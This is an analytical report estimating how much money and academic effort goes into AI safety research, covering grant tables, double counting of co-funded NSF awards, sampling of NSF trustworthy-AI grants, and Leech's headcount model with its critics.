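When McAleese analysed the 2024 grants, he arrived at $111.2 million:

| Source | 2024, $ million |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 |
| SFF | 13.2 |
| NSF's SLES | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 |
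| FLI | 5.0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.0 |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies | 3.0 |
| Manifund, a crowdfunding site | 1.5 |
| Other | 1.0 |
| Total | 111.2 |

SLES is the only public programme named in the table, at 9.0% of the total. The table classifies money by who gave it, so it can't show how much universities spent. For example, an Open Philanthropy grant to a Berkeley professor would be in the first row. The table also has no row for the £100 million that the British government announced in 2023 for its Foundation Model Taskforce, although McAleese mentions it in his text.

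Several rows are uncertain. He estimated FLI's $5 million from the programmes it had announced. For SFF he counted $13.2 million of $19.86 million in grants, but SFF's chart now shows a 2024 total of $41 million. If two thirds of that larger sum also went to AI, the field's total rises to about $125 million and SLES's share falls to 8%. The $10 million for SLES is what NSF planned for the year, and the size of its second round has not been confirmed.

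A reader of the overview had earlier published a table projecting $189 million for the same year, using many of the same sources. It listed $20 million for the British taskforce, $30 million each for FLI and company safety teams, and $5 million for NSF. NSF's share of that total is 2.6%, and the British and US governments' combined share is 13%. The two tables differ mainly in which sources they include and how they spread multi-year commitments across years.

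### Counting a co-funded grant once

Counting all of SLES as public money overstates the government's share, because Open Philanthropy funded a quarter of it. If we subtract that quarter evenly across the two years, the public share in 2024 is $7.5 million, or 6.7% of $111.2 million.

Open Philanthropy and NSF both recorded the $5 million, so it may also appear in the table twice. An analyst who adds university press releases can count it a third time.

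Adding up funders' grant records can count Open Philanthropy's $5 million twice, because NSF handed it out along with $15 million of its own. One way to avoid this is to credit each dollar to its original donor, which gives NSF $15 million and Open Philanthropy $5 million. Another is to credit it to the last funder to hand it out, which gives NSF $20 million and takes $5 million off Open Philanthropy's total. The first rule is better for measuring public support.

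McAleese made this kind of correction for the Long-Term Future Fund, which received about 40% of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy. He subtracted those grants from Open Philanthropy's figures, but he does not mention doing the same for SLES. Whether the 2024 figures need the correction depends on which year he entered the gift under, since Open Philanthropy often records a multi-year grant all at once.

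| Treatment of SLES in 2024 | Public money, $ million | Field total, $ million | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it public | 10.0 | 111.2 | 9.0% |
| A quarter of it private | 7.5 | 111.2 | 6.7% |
| A quarter private, and $2.5 million removed from Open Philanthropy's row as a duplicate | 7.5 | 108.7 | 6.9% |
| A quarter private, and only projects clearly about advanced AI | 1.4 | 103.0 | 1.3% |

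The last row assumes that the second round had the same mix of projects as the first. The public share varies fivefold depending on which SLES projects count as concerning advanced AI, but double counting barely changes it.

Other pooled funds are harder to correct. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has grown to more than £27 million, and its backers now include OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), nobody has published how much each backer contributed, so an outsider cannot work out the government's share.

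### Private money in 2025 and 2026

Private funding has since grown far beyond McAleese's total. The bulletin gives these figures, in millions of dollars, as of 1 November 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 |
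| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Sum | 566 | 1,852 |

The rows overlap, so some money may be counted twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Manifund thinks this has little effect on the total, which seems right because removing BlueDot, Lightcone Commons and Manifund would lower the 2026 sum by only 3.5%.

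The increase from $111 million in 2024 to $566 million in 2025 does not show that research grew fivefold. The $409 million for Coefficient includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own 2025 figure for technical AI safety, security and building up the field is $351 million. That is more than five times what McAleese recorded for Coefficient in 2024, but it includes training and other activities besides research.

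The 2026 column is less reliable because much of it is planned spending. Coefficient's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, not only those from AI. Coefficient's public database listed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two relevant funds, but Manifund found that the database omitted some very large grants, including $160 million to a single organisation. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants.

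Even so, private funding far exceeds public funding. The hypothetical $9 million a year for AI Forge would be 0.5% of the private sum expected for 2026. Manifund mentions AI Forge only among the programmes it leaves out of its table.

Some of the private money goes to universities. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that concentrates on academic research, gave $10 million to 27 safety projects in 2025. McAleese subtracted grants from effective-altruist funds, but Schmidt Sciences is not one of them. Under a literal reading of his rule, its grants to academics would count as academic funding and could raise his estimate for that category from $1 million to about $11 million without any new public money. His definition worked better when one group of donors dominated the field, and it has become less useful as others have joined.

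Nobody appears to have updated the estimate of academic funding. McAleese's January 2025 revision kept it at $1 million, and his 2024 table has no row for universities apart from SLES. The most ambitious database since then is Trace, which Manifund launched in August 2026. By November it covered $3.5 billion in grants from more than 800 funders. AI does most of the sorting by subject, and the compilers add their own guesses for funders that don't report donations. The only government body among its listed sources is the UK AI Security Institute, so NSF and UK Research and Innovation are missing.

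### Company safety teams

McAleese also estimated that companies spent $32 million on their own safety researchers in 2023, with a range of $19–54 million. He guessed the sizes of the teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London start-up, which totaled between 25 and 95 people. He multiplied each team's size by the cost per employee, which he took to be roughly twice an employee's salary. He based that multiple on the tax returns of two non-profits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages.

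McAleese's $32 million estimate for company teams depends mostly on guesses about team size, and he expected it to be too low because companies spend more on computing than non-profits do. The estimate is now only of historical interest, since his table gives Anthropic 164 employees. No comparable newer total seems to be available, and McAleese left company teams out of his 2024 table. If he had included them at $32 million, SLES would have made up 7% of the total instead of 9%.

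Recent company announcements can't be used to estimate spending on staff. In October 2026, for example, Nvidia committed computing that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is an in-kind gift to outside researchers, priced by the company that makes the chips.

### Grants from funders outside the list

Totals compiled from grant records miss all grants from funders the analyst did not include. This gap is shrinking for private donors, because Manifund and others keep finding new ones. Public agencies are harder to add because most of their safety grants are scattered among thousands of awards for other research. Coefficient puts its AI grants in a fund whose name identifies them, but finding NSF's safety grants requires reading award abstracts.

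McAleese's table includes no NSF grants except SLES, so it misses the kind of trustworthy-AI awards that the Federation of American Scientists counted. The missing awards are probably worth more than SLES was in 2024 if counted inclusively and much less if counted conservatively, but we can't work out how much less from a list of private funders.

The bias also grows over time. As analysts add more private donors but no public agencies, the public share of the total falls, even if government spending stays the same.

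## Sampling the National Science Foundation's AI awards

In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation in Washington, estimated how much of CISE's AI money went to trustworthy AI. Its analysts took a random sample of 500 NSF awards from fiscal years 2018 to 2022 so that they would not have to read every abstract.

They picked CISE because it is NSF's main directorate for AI research. CISE claims to provide about 79% of federal funding for fundamental computer science at US universities, according to the Computing Research Association's (2022) summary of NSF's budget request. That percentage covers only fundamental research, and a study of CISE misses all Defense Department spending on university computing.

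### Drawing and sorting the sample

The analysts first searched NSF's online award database for each fiscal year's CISE awards that matched any of nine terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "computer vision", "natural language processing", "reinforcement learning" and four abbreviations. The search returned about 1,000 awards a year, many of them not about AI. The analysts made it broad on purpose because they could discard irrelevant awards later but could not recover missed ones. They believed they had nearly all of CISE's AI grants, but the list omits "deep learning" and "neural network", so the search would have missed any abstract that used only those terms.

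The number of awards found depends heavily on the choice of keywords. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) searched all of NSF for the single term "artificial intelligence" and found 1,075 awards active between 1998 and 2017, worth $494 million. The nine-term search found almost that many awards every year in one directorate. AI research grew over that time, but much of the difference must come from the longer list of terms and the irrelevant results it returned.

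Next, the analysts gave every award a random number and kept the 100 awards with the lowest numbers in each year. They read each one's title and abstract and assigned it a main research direction, and in some cases a second or third.

| Category | What it covered | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Reliability on unfamiliar or hostile inputs; finding ways a system can fail | Training data that stops an image model from learning accidental patterns |
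| Interpretability | Explaining existing models, or training models that are easier to explain | Finding which features of a CV raise its score in a ranking system |
| Fairness | Reducing harmful bias in the model itself | Removing racial or gender bias through training |
| Privacy | Making AI less intrusive | An algorithm that learns without private data |
| Capabilities | Better performance, and shared resources such as university computing clusters | A new model that sets a record on an image test |
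| Applications | Existing AI methods applied to another field | Testing an idea in climatology with rainfall and temperature data |
| Other | Awards not about AI, which the analysts removed | |

Many abstracts described plans to recruit researchers from under-represented groups. The analysts were interested in how models behave, so they did not count these plans as fairness research.

The hardest awards to sort had several aims. If a project promised a model that performed better and was easier to interpret, the analysts would put it under capabilities and record interpretability as a secondary aim. They said many such decisions were judgement calls. *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023) describes the same difficulty with research papers, most of which address trustworthy AI only in part or in one application.

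### What the analysts found

In most years, between 10% and 15% of CISE's AI money went to projects whose main aim was one of the four trustworthy-AI directions. The analysts saw no clear trend over the five years. Including projects with a secondary or tertiary aim of this kind raised the share for the whole period to about 18%.

Robustness and safety received about 6% of the AI money, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. None of these three showed a clear trend. Privacy research grew quickly, but the study gives two figures for its final share. The summary reports a rise from 0.1% to about 5%, while the main text reports a rise from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022, when privacy overtook robustness. These final figures conflict unless the summary refers to something other than the 2022 share. The analysts could not explain the growth, which picked up around 2020.

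These findings are also hard to reconcile. Robustness, interpretability and fairness add up to about 10%. If they held steady while privacy rose from almost nothing to 5% or 6%, the total should have grown by about half, which would be a trend. Perhaps the other directions shrank slightly, or perhaps the yearly figures were too erratic to show the growth.

The Federation of American Scientists concluded that NSF should spend more on trustworthy AI. It argued that companies have too little incentive to do some of this research and that academics could do it usefully. It also wanted NSF to consider trustworthiness when judging every AI proposal, perhaps by requiring applicants to explain how their projects contribute to it.

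### Converting the share into dollars

The analysts estimate that NSF spends nearly $800 million a year on AI, so their 10–15% comes to about $80–120 million by this report's calculation. By comparison, they estimate that NSF spends around $20 million a year on its dedicated trustworthy-AI programmes, including SLES.

But the percentages describe CISE, while the $800 million is for all of NSF. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's budget request for fiscal year 2023, CISE spent $344 million on AI in 2021, 49% of NSF's $702 million. Most of the rest came from directorates such as engineering, mathematics and physical sciences, and technology partnerships.

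| Base | AI money, $ million | 10% | 15% | 18%, with secondary aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of NSF, the analysts' round figure | 800 | 80 | 120 | 144 |
| All of NSF, 2021 | 702 | 70 | 105 | 126 |
| CISE, 2021 | 344 | 34 | 52 | 62 |

The CISE row is the most defensible because the percentages came from that directorate. It gives $34–52 million a year, including about $21 million for robustness and $7 million each for interpretability and fairness. The other directorates presumably fund some trustworthy AI too, though physicists and biologists are more likely to use AI as a tool than to study its reliability. If those directorates spent 5% of their AI money on trustworthy AI, that would add $18 million and bring NSF's total to $52–70 million.

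The 18% column overstates funding for trustworthy AI, because it counts a whole grant even when trustworthy AI was only the project's third aim. If a $600,000 project spends a tenth of its effort on explaining its model, the column includes $540,000 that pays for other work.

NSF's total is also uncertain. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reports more than $800 million for "AI-related activities" in fiscal year 2023, although NSF had requested $734 million for AI that year. NSF warns that its AI figures may overlap with those for other topics, so an award for something like secure computing hardware might count under more than one heading.

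SLES can be added to these estimates without double counting because NSF launched it after the sample period. Adding another dedicated programme, Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, could cause double counting, since any CISE awards it made before October 2022 may already be among the 5,000.

### How much chance could change the result

The analysts sampled a hundred awards a year and removed those that were not about AI, but their write-up does not give the number left. Suppose 60 of the 100 concerned AI and seven of those were mainly about trustworthy AI. The share would be 11.7%, with a 95% interval for sampling uncertainty of about 6% to 22%. The true share could then be half the estimate or nearly double it.

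The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes. All the counts are invented, and the intervals use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small numbers.

| Sample | AI awards | Trustworthy AI | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, fewer AI awards | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 5–26% |
| One year | 60 | 7 | 11.7% | 6–22% |
| One year, three times the sample | 180 | 21 | 11.7% | 8–17% |
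| Five years combined | 300 | 35 | 11.7% | 9–16% |

The row with 40 AI awards may be closer to the truth than the one with 60. GovCIO Media counted about 500 new AI projects across all of NSF in 2023. If NSF funded a similar number each year during the study period, AI projects were at most half of the 1,000 awards that the search returned for CISE. This is only weak evidence, because the two counts may define an AI project differently.

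The analysts chose 100 awards a year because they could sort that many by hand. They did not expect the proportions to change much if they read two or three times as many, which is reasonable for the five-year average. The estimate for a single year is much less certain, and tripling the sample would narrow its uncertainty interval by almost half.

The finding of no trend is therefore weak. If the true share had doubled from 8% in 2018 to 16% in 2022, comparing 60 AI awards from each year would detect the change at the usual significance level only about a quarter of the time. The growth in privacy research is uncertain for the same reason. If the sample had no privacy awards among 60 in 2018 and four among 60 in 2022, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. Similar results in 2020 and 2021 would make the growth more convincing.

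### Large awards and money shares

The intervals above are for the number of awards, but the analysts estimated shares of money, which are less certain because awards vary so much in size. The AI awards in *Mapping the co-evolution* averaged about $460,000, while NSF expected each of its AI institutes to receive up to $20 million over five years. NSF funded 14 of these institutes in fiscal years 2020 and 2021, and trustworthy AI was one of the themes.

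If there were 60 AI awards of $500,000 each and seven were for trustworthy AI, trustworthy AI would get 11.7% of the money. Replacing one of the other 53 awards with a $20 million institute would lower that share to 7%, while replacing one of the seven would raise it to 46%. The number of trustworthy-AI awards would be seven in all three cases. The analysts read about a tenth of the list, so any particular institute on it had about a one in ten chance of entering the sample. TRAILS (2025) gives its launch date as May 2023, too late for its award to have distorted the results.

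Less extreme differences in award size also reduce precision. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the total money divided by the sum of the squares of the individual awards. Suppose the 60 awards consist of 40 at $300,000, 15 at $600,000 and five at $2 million. They total $31 million, so the effective sample size, calculated in millions, is 31² ÷ 29, or about 33. For estimating a share of money, these 60 awards are roughly as informative as 33 equal ones. The interval for a share of 11.7% then widens from 6–22% to about 5–27%.

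A bigger sample would not correct mistakes in sorting. Suppose 12 of every 100 AI awards are for trustworthy AI, and a reader misses two of them and wrongly includes four of the other 88. She reports 14%, which is close to the true 12%, but 4 of the 14 awards she counted do not belong there. The usual check is to have a second person sort the same awards independently and measure how often the two agree. The analysts did not report such a check, but they published the sampled grants with their labels, so others can challenge individual decisions.

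### Advanced-AI risk in the sample

The study cannot be used directly for a conservative count, because its categories describe properties of a model, not the danger researchers had in mind. For example, the hypothetical grants on road signs and deception could both go under robustness. The analysts did not report how much of the 6% under "robustness/safety" concerned advanced systems.

They did urge NSF to focus on making large models such as GPT-4 more reliable. Few of the sampled projects could have done that, because the study's last fiscal year ended in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and researchers wrote their proposals even earlier. Most safety research on language models came later. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which examined papers at machine-learning and ethics conferences, found 34 on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. NSF's awards may not have changed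 at the same pace, but their mix in 2026 may well differ from that of 2018–2022.

One could count robustness and interpretability research as partly relevant to advanced AI and discount its funding accordingly. The two areas together received about 8% of CISE's AI money, or $27.5 million, in 2021. Their contribution would be $2.8 million a year if each dollar is worth ten cents of direct work, or $275,000 if it is worth one cent. The sample provides no basis for choosing between those discounts.

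Sorting the published sample again with advanced-AI risk as a category would work better, though it could only set an upper limit on the spending. McAleese's best guess for academic work on advanced AI worldwide was $1 million a year, which is 0.3% of CISE's 2021 AI money. If CISE had provided the whole $1 million through grants of average size, a sample of 300 AI awards would include slightly less than one of them on average, and there would be about a 40% chance of finding none. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of AI awards were of this kind, which is a limit of roughly $3.4 million a year. That would rule out CISE spending tens of millions on advanced-AI risk in those years, but it would not show whether CISE spent $1 million or nothing.

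### Similar studies since 2023

There appears to be no repeat of the study with awards from 2023 or later, and no comparable study of another agency. The most similar project, *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), searched US federal funding notices for AI terms and reviewed the matches by hand. (A NOFO is a notice of funding opportunity, in which an agency invites applications.) It found 407 grant awards that funded AI or encouraged recipients to use it, but did not estimate the share devoted to safety. The funding notices revealed AI grants that spending records missed, so a search of award records alone can be incomplete. Only nine grant programmes in the data had AI-specific conditions or review criteria, so the federal agencies studied had mostly not adopted the sort of requirement that the Federation of American Scientists recommended to NSF.

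*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how language models affect federal research funding. It uses public data on awards from NSF and the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, with start dates as late as 2025. The same records could also be used to count AI safety awards.

### What a repeat would need

A new search would need more keywords, such as "deep learning", "foundation model", "large language model" and "super intelligence", a label NSF has recently adopted. To make the results comparable, the analyst should also run the original nine terms and report both shares.

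The sample should also include awards from outside CISE. The fiscal year 2026 edition of NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists $342 million for CISE out of $636 million in the 2024 spending plan, or 54%. The 2026 request reduces CISE's share to $285 million of $655 million, or 43%, with large increases for biology and geosciences. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) again requests $655 million for AI. Congress may decide otherwise, but if NSF's AI money does shift towards other sciences, CISE's awards will become less representative of NSF's AI funding as a whole.

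Other agencies account for even more of the funding. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, puts US government spending on AI research and development at $2.9 billion in fiscal year 2022. NSF's $702 million the year before is about a quarter of that, and CISE's $344 million is about an eighth. Not all of the $2.9 billion goes to universities, so an analyst would have to separate university grants from company contracts and spending on government laboratories.

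The sample would have to be larger. An analyst who expects 600 AI awards among 1,000 search results would need to read about 430 results for each year to estimate a share of about 12% to within three percentage points. At ten minutes each, that would take roughly 72 hours for each year sampled, or twice that with a second reader. She should include every very large award and sample only from the smaller ones, so that institutes count at their true weight and their inclusion doesn't depend on luck.

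A language model could do some of the sorting. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to assign up to three research subfields to each of 4,414 NSF award titles, and AI and machine learning made up 23% of the labels. The paper used these labels to describe the range of topics in its training data, and broad subjects are much easier to label than safety aims. A title like "Learning under uncertainty" could belong to a safety project or to one on advertising. To identify safety awards, the model would have to read abstracts, and people would have to check a sample of its decisions, including the awards it rejected.

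For each award, readers should record the risk it addresses separately from the property it studies. They could mark whether the abstract mentions harm from present systems, severe harm from much more capable ones, both or neither. They could also note what kind of system the researchers plan to study. This would separate a robustness project on medical scans from a project on keeping an AI agent under human control.

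Random sampling is a poor way to measure very rare awards. If the true share of advanced-AI awards is 0.3%, estimating it to within 0.2 percentage points would require a sample of nearly 2,900 AI awards, almost five years' worth at 600 a year. It would be less work to search all the abstracts for terms such as "alignment", "loss of control" and "deception", read every match, and then use a random sample of the remaining awards to estimate how many the search had missed.

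Finally, the analyst would need to state whether she adds up announced awards, commitments or spending, because continuing grants and cancellations can make these amounts very different.

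## Estimating academic effort from headcounts

Grant records miss the research that academics do on their ordinary salaries. A headcount can include it, but the analyst has to guess how much of each person's work is relevant. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, made the headcount estimate that McAleese later cited. Leech was answering a common claim among effective altruists that hardly anyone works on AI safety. In 2017, for example, 80,000 Hours put the number at fewer than 100 people worldwide. Leech thought such figures were too low because they left out research by people with no connection to the movement.

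### Leech's argument

Leech compared the dedicated community, which he called "EA safety", with the rest of academia. The dedicated community consisted of organisations such as FHI, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. Perhaps a third of its work took place at universities, but he assigned all of it to the dedicated community to avoid counting it twice.

The dedicated community is small even beside a single academic subfield. Some research that makes AI more capable also makes present systems safer. Robustness research is the usual example, because a system that fails on noisy input is both unsafe and not very useful. Some research on the safety of present systems should also help with much more advanced ones. If both overlaps exist, a small fraction of a very large field could match the entire output of a tiny one. Leech concluded that academia's contribution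 was at least of the same order as the dedicated community's. He was confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in his specific numbers.

The lists he found differed widely in how many people they counted in the dedicated community. Ninety-four people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, since late 2018, and to his knowledge 37 of them worked on safety full time. An annual literature review covered about 110 researchers who published in 2019. The AI Watch database listed 778 people, many of them inactive or working on other risks. About 100 people seems a fair figure for comparison.

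For academia, Leech estimated that 84,000–103,000 computer scientists were working on AI. He calculated the relevant share of their work as follows:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR is the share of academic AI work that is relevant to the safety of advanced AI.
- C is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable.
- S is the share that aims at short-term safety, meaning the safety of present systems.
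- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety, meaning the control of far more advanced systems.

Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives the number doing relevant work. SL appears in both terms, so the formula simplifies to SR = SL × (C × CS + S). Halving SL therefore halves the estimate, whatever the other values are.

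Leech put his own guesses into an online model, but warned readers not to trust its average outputs and told them to substitute their own guesses. As an example with invented values, suppose C is 70%, S is 5%, CS and SL are both 10%, and there are 90,000 academics. The part in brackets is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.05, or 0.12, so SR is 1.2% and 1,080 academics count as relevant. Leech discounted this adjacent work by 80% for relevance, which would leave the equivalent of 216 dedicated researchers, about twice the size of the dedicated community at the time.

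| Change to the example | Relevant academics | After the discount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,080 | 216 |
| 84,000 academics | 1,008 | 202 |
| 103,000 academics | 1,236 | 247 |
| CS is 20% | 1,710 | 342 |
| CS is zero | 450 | 90 |
| SL is 1% | 108 | 22 |
| Discount is 98% | 1,080 | 22 |

The result depends mostly on SL and the discount, which are guesses. It hardly depends on the size of the academic field, the only input Leech could check against data. With the other values fixed, academia matches a dedicated community of 100 people if SL is a little under 5%.

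SL and the 80% discount also serve similar purposes. Leech hoped the overlap percentages would capture the difference between people who are trying to solve the problem and people who aren't, but he wasn't sure they did. If the discount reflects the same concern, the model discounts academics' work twice and the estimate is too low.

However, the formula can overstate academic effort because it has no term for working time. Leech did adjust his count of the dedicated community for the share of time people spent on safety. If the average academic spends 40% of her week on research and the rest on teaching and administration, the 216 in the example become 86.

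To keep the estimate low, Leech excluded companies and other disciplines. Commercial AI research produced only about a tenth as many papers as academic research, though he acknowledged that paper counts are a weak measure of impact.

### Does work on present systems help?

Leech called the assumption behind SL the "mid-term safety hypothesis" and gave it a weak and a very weak form. The weak form is that at least some work on current systems will transfer to aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means making an extremely advanced system act in line with human goals. The very weak form is that at least some of this work will probably help, though not necessarily in a technical way. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, keeps a list of AI systems that met their stated objective in ways nobody intended. Leech had found it useful for persuading sceptical specialists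 that the control problem exists.

Both forms are plausible, but because they are limited to "at least some", they support a value of SL above zero without giving any reason to prefer 10% to 0.1%. At 0.1%, academia in the example would contribute the equivalent of two people. The very weak form also fits the formula badly, because overlap between research topics can't measure the benefit of winning over a sceptic. Leech accepted that the relevance of academic work could be close to nothing if short-term and long-term safety are two different kinds of problem.

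As a check, Leech looked for mainstream research that had already proved useful. One example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants from how they behave. He called it a limited but fruitful way to think about teaching human values to a machine. He also listed methods for learning from human feedback, adversarial training (which exposes a model to deliberately misleading inputs so that it learns to resist them), and AIXI, a mathematical description from 2000 of an ideal learning agent. These examples show that SL was not zero, but estimating it as a percentage would also require counting the research that led nowhere.

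SL also differs between subfields. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored existing areas by how much they help prevent an existential catastrophe, and called the scores entirely subjective. Critch gave only 1 out of 10 to research on robustness to unfamiliar data, one of the largest sources of overlap in arguments like Leech's. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason, got 3. In the example, 10,800 academics do work that bears on short-term safety. Suppose 10,000 of them are in areas with an SL of 5% and 800 are in areas with an SL of 50%. The smaller group then supplies 400 of the 900 relevant researchers. A single average for the whole field hides this difference, and someone estimating SL may have only one group in mind.

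Counting by topic can mislead even when the topic is well chosen. A grant analyst would classify all research on explaining AI decisions as interpretability, but a commenter on Leech's post who worked on AI for hospital radiology believed that over 90% of it does little to show how models work inside. He pointed to experiments in which popular explanation methods failed to help people predict what a model would do. In his view, most of this research aims to increase users' trust.

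Since 2020 the dedicated community has moved towards studying present systems. In McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, most of the technical staff work on empirical subjects such as aligning language models, resistance to misuse and robustness. The active groups he classes under agent foundations have only eight of 620 full-time equivalents. The specialists now act as if the weak form were true, and their topics look much more like those of ordinary computer science departments than they did in 2020. That is a reason to raise SL above whatever seemed right then, although the specialists could be wrong about what will transfer.

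### The replies to Leech

A commenter named Buck made the most detailed criticism. He thought alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. He guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, and said this implied a much larger discount than 80%.

The arithmetic supports Buck on the discount. If 100 dedicated researchers produce 70% of the value, academia's 30% equals the output of about 43 of them, so the 1,080 academics in the example need a discount of 96%. Buck's figure is still compatible with Leech's main conclusion if "the same order" means within a factor of ten. Buck gave roughly a 30% chance that Leech was about right.

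Buck also noticed that Leech had listed about nine useful academic contributions from two decades, but had then named two pieces of work from the dedicated community in 2019 alone that he considered more significant than any of them. Leech answered that he had only listed what he happened to know, and that if someone with his shallow knowledge of AI could think of nine, there were probably many more. He agreed that weighting by value would be better than counting heads and asked whether anyone had reviewed contributions to alignment that way. Without such a review, both Buck's 70% and Leech's 80% are guesses.

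Another commenter was very unsure how much less useful research becomes when its author doesn't know about the risk it might reduce. A 10% loss seemed possible to him, and a 98% loss would not have surprised him much either. In the example, those discounts leave 972 and 22 equivalent researchers. He didn't conclude that funders should ignore academia, because if motive matters that much, persuading academics to care about the problem could bring huge gains.

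Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted the central point but said it applies to most causes, since nearly all have a large adjacent field. A second commenter compared AI safety to animal welfare, saying it would be odd to call that cause well served because many academics study animals. Leech replied that the absolute amount of work still matters for planning, since a safety researcher should want to know whether thousands of capable people are about to join her.

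Todd's objection matters to a donor choosing between causes, but it doesn't affect an estimate of how much academic work exists. The animal comparison is more damaging, because it shows that the size of the adjacent field is no evidence for SL. Nearly all AI research could be irrelevant to controlling advanced AI, just as nearly all zoology could be irrelevant to farm animals.

Commenters raised two further objections to adding people up. One pointed out that some parts of safety are complements. If preventing a disaster requires both robustness and alignment, a thousand people working on robustness can't make up for a shortage of people working on alignment. Leech said he hadn't meant to suggest that direct work was unnecessary. Another commenter argued that nearly all dedicated safety research favours safety over capability, while most academic AI research is neutral or favours capability.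 The formula doesn't account for this difference. In the worked example, 630 of the 1,080 relevant academics are capabilities researchers, and the model counts their contribution to safety without subtracting anything for the more powerful systems they help to build.

Leech is still right that counts restricted to the dedicated community leave out some useful academic research. But his claim about the size of that research is unsupported, because it depends on a value of SL that neither he nor his critics could measure. He later judged that his numbers were probably wrong but his argument was sound. That is slightly too generous, because "at least the same order" is itself a claim about numbers.

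### A narrower version of the model

Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, adapted Leech's method for 80,000 Hours. He wanted to count only people working directly on existential risk, so he changed Leech's percentages to fit that definition. He also added academics outside computer science and made two estimates from lists of organisations.

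| Method | Mean, technical researchers | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 | 76–536 |
| McAleese's list of organisations | 267 | 110–552 |
| Adapted from Leech | 580 | 125–1,848 |

The figures are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on the problem count as one. Hilton combined the three methods, added people in governance and advocacy, and estimated about 400 people, three quarters of them doing technical work.

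The version based on Leech's method gives the highest mean and by far the widest interval. The extra 300 or so researchers could be academics missing from the lists, but the estimate of 580 also covers the dedicated organisations, and a long upper tail raises the mean. All three intervals also overlap heavily. Hilton excluded indirect work, which was the main thing Leech wanted to include, so the table can't confirm Leech's larger claim.

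### From researchers to dollars

To turn a headcount into a funding estimate, the analyst has to convert people into research time, price that time, and find out who paid for it. Suppose each of the 1,080 academics in the example spends half her time on research, and a full year of research costs an average of $150,000 across professors and doctoral students, including overheads. The time share and the cost are both invented.

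| SL | Relevant academics | Cost of their research time | Cost after the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,080 | $81 million | $16.2 million |
| 1% | 108 | $8.1 million | $1.6 million |

In the two dollar columns, the $81 million is the full amount universities and their sponsors pay, however useful the research turns out to be. The $16.2 million is what the same progress would cost if dedicated researchers produced it at the same cost per year. Comparing a discounted academic figure with undiscounted private grants therefore mixes two different measures. At these costs, McAleese's best guess of $1 million a year would pay for the research time of about 13 academics.

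The average cost per person is hard to estimate because the 84,000–103,000 academics work in many countries and range from students to senior professors. Splitting the cost by payer is harder. If an NSF grant covers a student's stipend, adding the headcount estimate to a sum of NSF awards counts that stipend twice. The analyst would have to subtract grant funding from the headcount estimate, leaving only the time that universities pay for themselves.

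Leech's academic total also leaves out university centres such as CHAI, which he counted with the dedicated community. If a third of the roughly 100 dedicated researchers worked at universities, his total omits about 33 people whose university-paid time should count as academic funding.

### Has academia outgrown the dedicated community?

Leech expected academia to do more safety research over time and eventually to dwarf the dedicated community. He thought junior academics were much more favourable to alignment than their seniors, and that more capable systems would give everyone a stronger economic reason to solve the problem. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023), by a doctoral student in Amsterdam, similarly predicted that academia would grow faster than independent research and non-profit organisations and, with less certainty, faster than company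 teams.

McAleese counted about 300 full-time equivalents in technical safety in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), and about 600 in 2025. Judging by the groups' names, universities have roughly 135 of the 620 full-time equivalents in the active organisations on his 2025 list, or 22%. Leech guessed that universities made up a third of the dedicated community in 2020. The comparison is only partial because the two shares come from different lists, but it gives no sign that universities are taking over. Of the 30 organisations on the 2025 list that began in 2023 or later, only two are university groups, and they have eight of the 30 organisations' 243 full-time equivalents. Most of the others are companies and non-profits.

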